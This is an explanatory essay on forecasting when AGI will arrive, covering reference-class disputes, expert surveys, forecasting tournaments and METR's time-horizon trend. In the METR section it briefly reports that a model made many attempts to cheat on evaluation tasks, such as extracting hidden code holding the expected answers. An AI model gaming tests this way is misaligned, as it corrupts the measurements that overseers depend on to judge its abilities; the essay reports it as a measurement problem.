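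Steam is a general-purpose technology, but it was also part of the Industrial Revolution, which Hanson counts as a 144-fold acceleration. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added at most about 0.4 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, and that this peak came only after 1850, some 80 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Individual technologies can therefore look slow and modest even when they belong to an era of explosive growth. To choose between these reference classes, a forecaster has to decide whether AI is one more technology or the start of a new era, which is most of the question the forecast was meant to answer.

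### A class with no successes

A LessWrong user who wrote as "taw" placed the expectation that AI will soon transform everything in the same reference class as all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, whether good or evil. Taw put the success rate of such beliefs at 0% and dismissed the expectation about AI too.

Even if 100 such beliefs had all failed, Laplace's rule would give the next one about a 1% chance of being right. An observation selection effect also biases the record of prophecies that everyone will die. All of them must have failed so far, because nobody would be left to record a success. The record also depends on who counts as a believer. The physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1933 conceived of the chain reaction behind nuclear weapons, expected physics to change the world and was right. A class that included people like him would have some successes, but taw's class would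 exclude him if it covers only beliefs that resemble religious ones.

Still, the comparison is a reminder that people are prone to expect a dramatic future, and that their confidence alone is poor evidence for one. It provides no evidence about how AI works.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky answered both Hanson and taw in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He complained that such debates turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. To show how easy this is, he put self-improving AI in a class whose only other members are the origin of life and the point at which human design began to work alongside evolution. Anyone who expected things to continue much as before would have been badly wrong both times.

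| Class | Members | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth modes | Animal brains, hunting, farming, industry | An economy that doubles every few weeks, probably within a century |
| General-purpose technologies | Steam, electricity, computers | Gradual change over decades |
| Beliefs in a new world | Religious and other prophecies | No new world |
| New kinds of design process | The origin of life, human design | A change too large to predict from earlier trends |

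Yudkowsky pointed out that whatever happens, one of these classes will seem obvious in hindsight. If a single AI rapidly improves itself, people will say it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy accelerates, they will compare it to the invention of farming. If nothing much happens, they will compare the predictions of AGI to the biblical prophecies of Daniel.

Yudkowsky accused people of choosing a reference class to support a conclusion they already held, then presenting the result as the neutral outside view. In the comments, he and Hanson argued about what to expect from meeting aliens. Hanson thought past contacts between peoples were the obvious guide. Yudkowsky replied that those contacts had become more peaceful as technology advanced, so one could just as well extrapolate that trend and conclude that aliens would be extremely peaceful.

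In a passage Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson warned that people who dislike an outside view usually explain why their own case is exceptional, as investors did during the dotcom boom, so we should expect the same excuse about the next great acceleration. He recommended keeping "a wary open mind".

This is good advice for ordinary projects. The promoters of the Edinburgh tram could no doubt have listed many ways their line differed from the railways that had gone over budget. But Hanson's class consists entirely of exceptions, and a forecaster in 1700 who ruled out any break with seven thousand years of farming would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

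Yudkowsky accepts the outside view where the evidence supports it. In one of his examples, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They said they had also finished similar work one day before the deadline in the past, so they would have forecast better from this record than from their plans. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones. The growth modes aren't a large set of similar cases, so the method's success with essays is no reason to trust it with AI.

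He later suggested that a forecaster is only drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another. Hanson's growth modes might pass this test because animal brains and farming already differ so much that AI hardly stands out. The test should therefore also require the members to be similar enough for their average to be informative.

Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion, and had given many arguments besides the one based on growth modes. Yudkowsky granted that Hanson usually kept arguing, but maintained that in the post with the warning he had treated any further argument as suspect. Hanson's main defence was that some categories have earned more trust than others. He preferred those that a substantial community of researchers had found useful on related problems, and he thought "self-improving" intelligence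 had no such record.

This rule would make selective searching harder, because people couldn't invent a class to suit the occasion. But it wouldn't settle the dispute, since economists have long used both growth eras and general-purpose technologies. Yudkowsky's alternative is to reason about causes and draw only loose conclusions, for example, that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly. This avoids false precision, but such conclusions are even harder to score than a forecast for the next century, and critics on LessWrong doubted that the method does better than chance.

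Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* asked people to stop using the term "outside view" and say what they were actually doing. He guessed that by 2021 only about a fifth of its uses involved a reference class, and he had heard people call Cotra's model of biological anchors both an outside view and an inside view. A later reviewer who had found the term very helpful called a permanent ban too extreme and thought the slogan had made conversations worse. The reviewer would have preferred Kokotajlo to ask people to pause and consider a more specific term. Kokotajlo called that version "very sensible" but stood by his own.

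The milder advice is enough here, because readers can see how much data Hanson's forecast uses when it is called "an extrapolation from three speed-ups" rather than "the outside view".

### Combining several models

If no class is clearly right, a forecaster could use several. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, recommended this in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013). His example is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. You can predict how much you will like a restaurant from online reviews, a friend's opinion and your own taste for Asian food, weighting each by how reliable it tends to be. You can then adjust for what you know about the particular case. If you have just eaten miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, it would be better to ignore the reviews and wait.

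Muehlhauser also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others. He quotes Yudkowsky's later complaint that forecasters who rely on a single class claim to know too much, for instance by predicting that the next growth mode will have a doubling time between a month and a year. Combining classes would give a wider range that better reflects their uncertainty.

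Muehlhauser cites the speed of individual computer processors to show that knowledge of causes can beat a trend. Speeds had risen for decades but stalled around 2004, and engineers understood that this was because smaller transistors leaked more current. A researcher who later examined the industry's forecasts for him found a more mixed record. The forecasts had identified the leakage problems well in advance and predicted roughly when they would become critical. But the 2001 to 2005 editions still projected speeds that proved far too high, although the industry described these as targets.

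The weights are hard to set. Election forecasters can check polls against earlier results, and machine-learning researchers who combine models can test each mixture against known outcomes. There are no past AGI arrivals to show whether growth modes deserve more weight than electricity, so forecasters have to judge how much each class resembles AGI and choose the weights accordingly. Combining classes still protects them from relying entirely on one bad class.

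### An average of many classes

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff went further than Muehlhauser by calculating a probability. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) uses dozens of historical rates to estimate the chance that superhuman AGI will cause human extinction. It concerns what happens after AGI arrives, but its method faces the same reference-class problem as a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

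He sorts the rates into broad classes and averages within each. The table gives his averages for a 50-year period. He set the weights by judgement. The weights below are a reconstruction, which reproduces his published totals if the last three classes share their weight equally.

| Class | What he counted | Rate | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that died out after humans and other capable animals arrived | 6.69% | 53% |
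| Known extinction threats | Estimated risk from asteroids, biological weapons and similar dangers | 0.005% | 38% |
| Earlier inventions | Threatening technologies, none of which caused extinction | 3.94% | 3% |
| Product defects | Serious faults in cars, medicines and meat | 2.29% | 3% |
| AI so far | Deaths linked to AI, extrapolated to eight billion | 0.07% | 3% |

The weighted sum of the rates is about 3.75%, nearly all of it from the class of newly dominant species. Freitas-Groff gave that class the most weight because comparisons between AGI and the arrival of humans are already common in arguments about AI risk. He considered the extrapolation from AI accidents very weak because AI systems had killed people in at most a few dozen incidents and none of the statistical distributions he tried fit the data.

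The total depends heavily on which classes are averaged. The figures below keep his other rates and the approximate weights, except where the table shows a change.

| Change to the average | Estimated chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 3.75% |
| Give all five classes equal weight | 2.6% |
| Leave out newly dominant species | 0.4% |
| Count only humans as a newly dominant species | 27% |
| Count all primates as newly dominant species | 0.26% |

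The last two rows show that the reference-class problem recurs within a single class. About half of all large animal species died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant case, the rate for newly dominant species is 50%. But Freitas-Groff points out that, as far as he knows, other clever animals have not wiped out any species. Spreading the human figure over the eight great ape species gives about 6%, and spreading it over 450 primate species gives 0.11%. Replacing his 6.69% with 50% or 0.11% in the average changes the total a hundredfold, although the number of extinct animals is the same.

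His class of earlier inventions has a similar weakness. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate depends on how many chances there have been. He starts with half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival, much as Laplace added imaginary days to the record of sunrises. His formula then gives about 4.5% if he groups the threatening inventions into ten categories, but only 0.5% if he counts about 90 of them one by one. (Both figures are for the first ten years after an invention.)

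The type of average matters just as much. The ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, because the larger number dominates. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%, because the tiny number pulls it down. Freitas-Groff calculated both kinds from his data, and the geometric mean of the odds, which he also used within each class, was 0.03%, less than a hundredth of the ordinary average. He therefore reports a range of about 0.03% to 4% for the mean and recommends treating the result as a starting point.

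He finds the complaint about reference class tennis "informative but not all that damning". He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that a spread of rates can still suggest a reasonable range. But the spread is less useful than he suggests, since his estimates for human extinction run from one in 10,000 to one in six, and changing which classes are included could extend the range further. His better defence is that once the classes are in a table, people can see which ones they need to reach a high or low number. For instance, someone who thinks the risk is above 10% probably has to rely heavily on what humans did to other large animals, and can then discuss whether AGI would resemble humans in the ways that caused those extinctions.

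## Earlier forecasts about AI: what their record says about new ones

People have been publishing dates for human-level AI since 1950, and enough of those dates have passed for others to check them. Although AGI itself has no precedents, these earlier forecasts can serve as a reference class, made up of forecasts rather than inventions. The base rate is the share that came true. By common agreement none has so far, so on this record a new forecast of AGI within twenty years looks likely to be wrong too.

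### Ninety-five dates

The best-known check is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI.

The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If the predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint. If they gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median answer. He left the dates unchanged for predictions of AI somewhat below or far above human level, since the database held about as many of each. He also marked each prediction as expert or non-expert, according to whether the predictor worked in a relevant field such as AI research or software.

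The experts' dates commonly differed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 by journalists, writers and other amateurs. The two sets had almost the same overall distribution, and so did the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nothing in the data suggested experts were better than amateurs at predicting when AI would arrive. They also found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, when it might save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

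The conclusion about experts is a little stronger than the data allow. Two groups can spread their guesses in the same way and still differ in accuracy, as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge. With only 33 amateur predictions, they could also easily have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points between the shares of experts and amateurs who predicted AI in 16 to 25 years. The database probably contains too many optimists, because people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to say so in public, as Muehlhauser points out in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* In a more representative survey from 1973, the most common answer for adult human-level intelligence was "more than 50 years", which was a good answer but set no upper limit.

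Still, there are sound reasons to expect experts to do badly. People become good at judgements they make repeatedly, provided they soon find out whether they were right. An AI researcher who predicts AGI in twenty years gets no such feedback. AGI is also harder to forecast if it needs new insights as well as hard work. Project managers can estimate roughly when a video game will be ready, but nobody knows how to predict when an insight will come. Muehlhauser gives the example of the mathematician David Hilbert, who reportedly spoke about three unsolved problems to an audience in the early 1920s. He said that probably all of them would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and none would see a proof of a certain fact about √2 raised to the power √2. Mathematicians proved the last of these within a few years and Fermat's theorem in 1994,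 but the Riemann hypothesis remains unproven.

### "Always twenty years away"

About two thirds of the predictions in the database fell outside the range of 16 to 25 years, so the claim that AGI has always been twenty years away is only partly true. Even where the claim holds, it only weakly supports the conclusion many people draw from it, that AGI is still twenty years away.

If AGI counts as not yet built, a forecaster who had predicted it "in twenty years" every year since 1960 would have been wrong in every forecast made up to 2006. Those forecasts would have failed whether AGI arrives in 2030, 2040 or 2300, so their failure can't help anyone choose between those dates. If it arrives in 2040, the forecast from 2020 would be exactly right and the later ones too pessimistic, but nobody will know that until 2040.

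Until an invention arrives, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, and forecasts that are too late can't yet be shown to be wrong. Any invention that people predicted too early will therefore have a run of failed forecasts behind it on the day it first works.

According to Muehlhauser, 43 participants in the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship estimated when a program would beat the human world champion. Thirteen named years between 1992 and 1995. At the end of 1996, those were the only forecasts that had come due, and all were wrong. A computer beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. One participant had named that year, and the other 29 had named a later year or said "never". Most of the wrong forecasts were therefore too pessimistic, but until 1997 only the optimists' errors were visible.

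Each failed forecast of AGI covers years in which AGI didn't arrive, and those years lower its probability slightly, as in Davidson's calculation. A forecaster who has already counted the years shouldn't count the failed forecasts as further evidence of difficulty. The failures are also a good reason to distrust the method behind them. If people say "twenty years" whatever the state of the field, another such forecast is no evidence that AGI is twenty years away or that it is further off. Armstrong and Sotala therefore recommend much more uncertainty about any date, rather than a later date.

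In repeated surveys of AI researchers in recent years, the expected date of AGI has moved earlier. This doesn't fit well with the saying that AGI always seems twenty years away, which would mean the date moved a year later every year.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The dates of 2047 and 2116 in the first section come from the largest published survey of this kind, conducted in 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues contacted everyone they could reach who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2022, and offered them $50 to take part. Of those contacted, 2,778 people (15%) responded. The survey avoids the worst problem with the database of predictions because the organisers chose whom to ask. The 85% who didn't reply might think differently, although checks found no large bias of this kind.

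One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about "full automation of labor", which requires machines that can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. For both questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

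They had asked the same questions in 2022 and in a 2016 round described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The table gives the years by which the combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

| Survey | Machines better at every task | Machines better at every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues, but in 2023 the researchers from those two gave about the same answers as the others, so the larger sample doesn't explain the change.

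Researchers had changed their forecasts for particular abilities much less. Both surveys included the same 32 narrower milestones, and the expected dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, with eleven moving later. Most of the milestones were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, it is hard to say why the overall forecast moved 13 years earlier when these dates changed so little.

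The 69-year gap between tasks and occupations, described in the first section, is even harder to explain. Grace and colleagues don't know its cause but suggest several possibilities. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may have pictured physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or forecast adoption despite the instructions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

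The question about tasks also showed a second framing effect. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and estimated the years, and their answers put a 50% chance at 17 years away. The other half were given fixed years and estimated the probabilities, and their answers implied a 50% chance at 34 years. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts, so the published estimate of 2047 weights the two equally.

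Both effects are larger than the 13-year shift. The shift is probably real, since the wording stayed the same and even the 34-year figure was shorter than the 37 years researchers gave in 2022. The dates deserve much less trust. Quoting 2116 as the view of AI researchers would be nearly as justified as quoting 2047. Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever they thought of when they read the question.

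Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 put the date at about 2054. An OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Both forecasts were decades too late, whereas the failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database all put progress too early. AI has advanced unusually fast in mathematics, so researchers may not be equally wrong about everything else.

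### A tournament for forecasters

AI researchers know their subject but have no special skill in forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, people who had done extremely well in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that were settled fairly soon. The others were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. They worked in teams over four months, and the organisers gave prizes for good arguments as well as for accuracy.

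The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for questions about the distant future they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages careful thought, but forecasters who share a mistake can still score well.

In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar collects the answers about AGI. One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which avoided the need to define it. Another asked for the date of "advanced AI", a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-style programming problems, and quickly learn an old video game. A survey after the tournament asked about AGI directly, defining it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the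 world to a similar degree.

| Question | Superforecasters | All specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% | 85% |
| Median year for "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| AGI by 2070 (later survey) | 13% | 25% |

Only five AI specialists answered the question about Bostrom. They gave 9% for 2030, 46% for 2050 and 87% for 2100, so they differed noticeably from the other specialists only for 2030.

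The superforecasters' answers are hard to reconcile. They gave a one in five chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 and a three in four chance that he would by 2100, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. A stricter definition might explain some of this, but not the answers about economic growth. In the later survey, the specialists gave a 16% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 10% chance of such growth before 2100. The longer period includes the shorter one, so its probability can't be lower. Skilled forecasters evidently have the same trouble with wording as AI researchers.

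By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI. Four outcomes concerned AI's abilities: scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI specialists 24.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

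These four results are weaker evidence than they look, because they all depended on the rapid improvement of language models, and a forecaster who didn't expect that would have been wrong about all four. They also don't justify a general rule that technology moves faster than forecasters expect. In the same tournament, both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the climate specialists' was 0.60 million. The specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about carbon capture.

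### The spread in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

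The panel's much-quoted date of 2050 is its median forecast if AGI arrives this century. The experts put the chance of that at 80%, which implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Their range is also wide. If AGI arrives this century, they see a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a conditional median of 2047. They were more cautious than the experts in 2022 but no longer are.

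*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The panel has already underestimated the pace of progress on some shorter-term questions. In spring 2026, it expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year, but the evaluation group METR had measured a model at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

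Some forecasters outside the panel expect AGI much sooner. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

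Progress in mathematics was a major reason for this change of mind. According to Patel, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Critics object that AI is proving other people's conjectures without asking deep questions of its own. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research, where a laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training more efficient. A system that can work through thousands of well-defined problems would be very useful there, even if it never had a profound idea.

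Two weeks later Patel hosted Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They disagreed about how far AI could speed up its own development with a fixed supply of computing power. Better AI would find better methods, which would produce still better AI, but nobody knows how long the gains would continue. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that this feedback loop would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040.

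| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
| Panel superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if it happens |
| Patel | At least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
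| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Differences in definition explain less of this spread than one might expect. Patel's milestone is harder than the panel's, because it requires AI to match the best expert in a field rather than outperform someone at the 90th percentile, yet Patel expects it about twenty years sooner. Erdil took the sceptical side in the debate but still expects full automation a decade before the panel's date, which covers only non-physical work, and 76 years before the 2023 survey's date for every occupation. Neither podcast guests nor the people in Armstrong and Sotala's database are a random sample of AI researchers.

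### From short questions to AGI

Forecasters' past records cannot directly settle this disagreement. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and anyone can check this with enough short-term questions. But Sarma and colleagues note that there are no resolved forecasts of AGI to check. Anyone who trusts a forecaster's AGI date because of their record on short-term questions is assuming that the skill carries over.

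Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI the most and specialists somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. A person whose date for AGI is based on an expectation of slow progress ought to move it earlier when progress turns out to be fast.

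But short-term questions often fail to separate people who disagree about AGI. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would do that year, and half expected machines better than humans at every task by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their median forecasts were close on most of the tests. They expected 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored 40.7%. They did worse on the combined revenue of three leading AI companies, expecting an annual rate of $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions barely correlated with people's views about long-term risks.

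Individual forecasters in that tournament also failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Applied to AGI, the rule would predict that AGI never arrives, and it would be right every year until AGI arrived.

The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. AI specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%, so a yes would favor the specialists' forecast by a factor of nine. A no would barely distinguish the two groups, because the specialists gave it 91% and the superforecasters 99%.

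A forecast of AGI usually combines a claim about when AI will reach some measurable level with a claim about what reaching it would mean. Short questions test only the timing. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later extended the trend in computer chess and predicted almost exactly when a program would beat the world champion. His accuracy about the date did not support Good's claim, because the program that beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, could only play chess.

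## The trend of AI's own performance: extrapolating without a comparison case

Kurzweil made his chess forecast by extrapolating the trend in the programs' strength, so he needed no reference class. If AI systems had a score for general ability, forecasters could extrapolate it to AGI in the same way, without deciding whether AI resembles evolution, electricity or a tram line. The most influential attempt at such a score is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

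### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to get a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies. A computer scores every answer.

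To find out how long the tasks take, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience, who made more than 800 attempts over 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, though the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues assume that a model's chance of completing a task of length *t* is

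1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

and they choose *h* and β to fit the model's results as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and a 20% chance on tasks four times as long. In practice, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

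METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the AI can work unattended for two hours.

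OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizons of the leading models from those six years lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a doubling every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days.

Models then began to outgrow the tasks. METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, but it had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest (METR, 2026). By May, it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's many attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer (METR, 2026).

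In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

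### From a horizon to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the time until AI reaches a given horizon is

doubling time × log₂(target/current horizon).

Suppose the current horizon is 8 hours and the target is 2,000 hours, about a working year. The target is 250 times longer, so reaching it takes about eight doublings. That is 56 months if each doubling takes seven months, or 32 months if each takes four. A forecaster who decides that AGI needs a horizon ten times longer, 20,000 hours, adds only 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the slower pace.

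The table starts from the latest measurement, taken as 40 hours in November 2026.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | Early 2028 | Mid-2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | Early 2030 | Mid-2028 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | Early 2032 | Mid-2029 |

Progress so far has been faster than the slower trend. At seven months per doubling, the time horizon would have grown from o3's 110 minutes to about 13 hours by November 2026. METR found three times that, but on a different set of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

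Cotra, who now works at METR, made the same mistake even though she knew that progress might have sped up. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by the end of the year. To allow for faster progress, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. The next leading model's horizon was measured at around 12 hours, though this measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By March she considered her forecast much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

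### Which years count

A forecaster choosing between doubling times of seven months and 3.6 months has to decide which past models belong to the same process as future ones. The insurer in the first section faced the same choice between a close class and a large one. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models from 2024 and early 2025, and placed little confidence in a trend based on them alone. Their full data implied a horizon of one working month in mid-2029. The recent models alone implied 2027 or even late 2026, which now looks closer to correct even though that estimate is less reliable.

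The fast years may also be exceptional. Since 2024, developers have spent far more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the recent acceleration, calculates that horizons now grow tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the computation and can no longer grow so quickly. The latest figures do not yet show this slowdown. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extrapolates the same data to a working year, fits one line from 2019 and another from 2023, which is sensible but leaves readers to decide which one to believe.

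### Which measure stands for general intelligence

Errors in the time horizons matter less than errors in how fast they double. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in those human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or four to eight months of progress.

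A more awkward problem is that successive doublings may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate each task's difficulty separately from its length. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result means forecasters can't assume the next tenfold increase will be as hard as the last. Their data also don't extend to the working-week tasks that the forecast now starts from.

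The kind of task matters more than the statistics. All of METR's original tasks could be scored automatically, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Even so, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to verify than on METR's suite.

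AI does much worse on work that requires judgement. The November update included a task in which models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks the trend lines badly overstate what AI can do in real jobs. He compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by the models' benchmark scores were 33 times longer than those on OpenAI's own work and 41 times longer than those on Google's. Redwood Research had estimated that the gap was only a factor of two or three for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies.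 The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Redwood's is for 50% horizons, and Naam compares internal work with horizons inferred from other benchmarks rather than with METR's own measurements.

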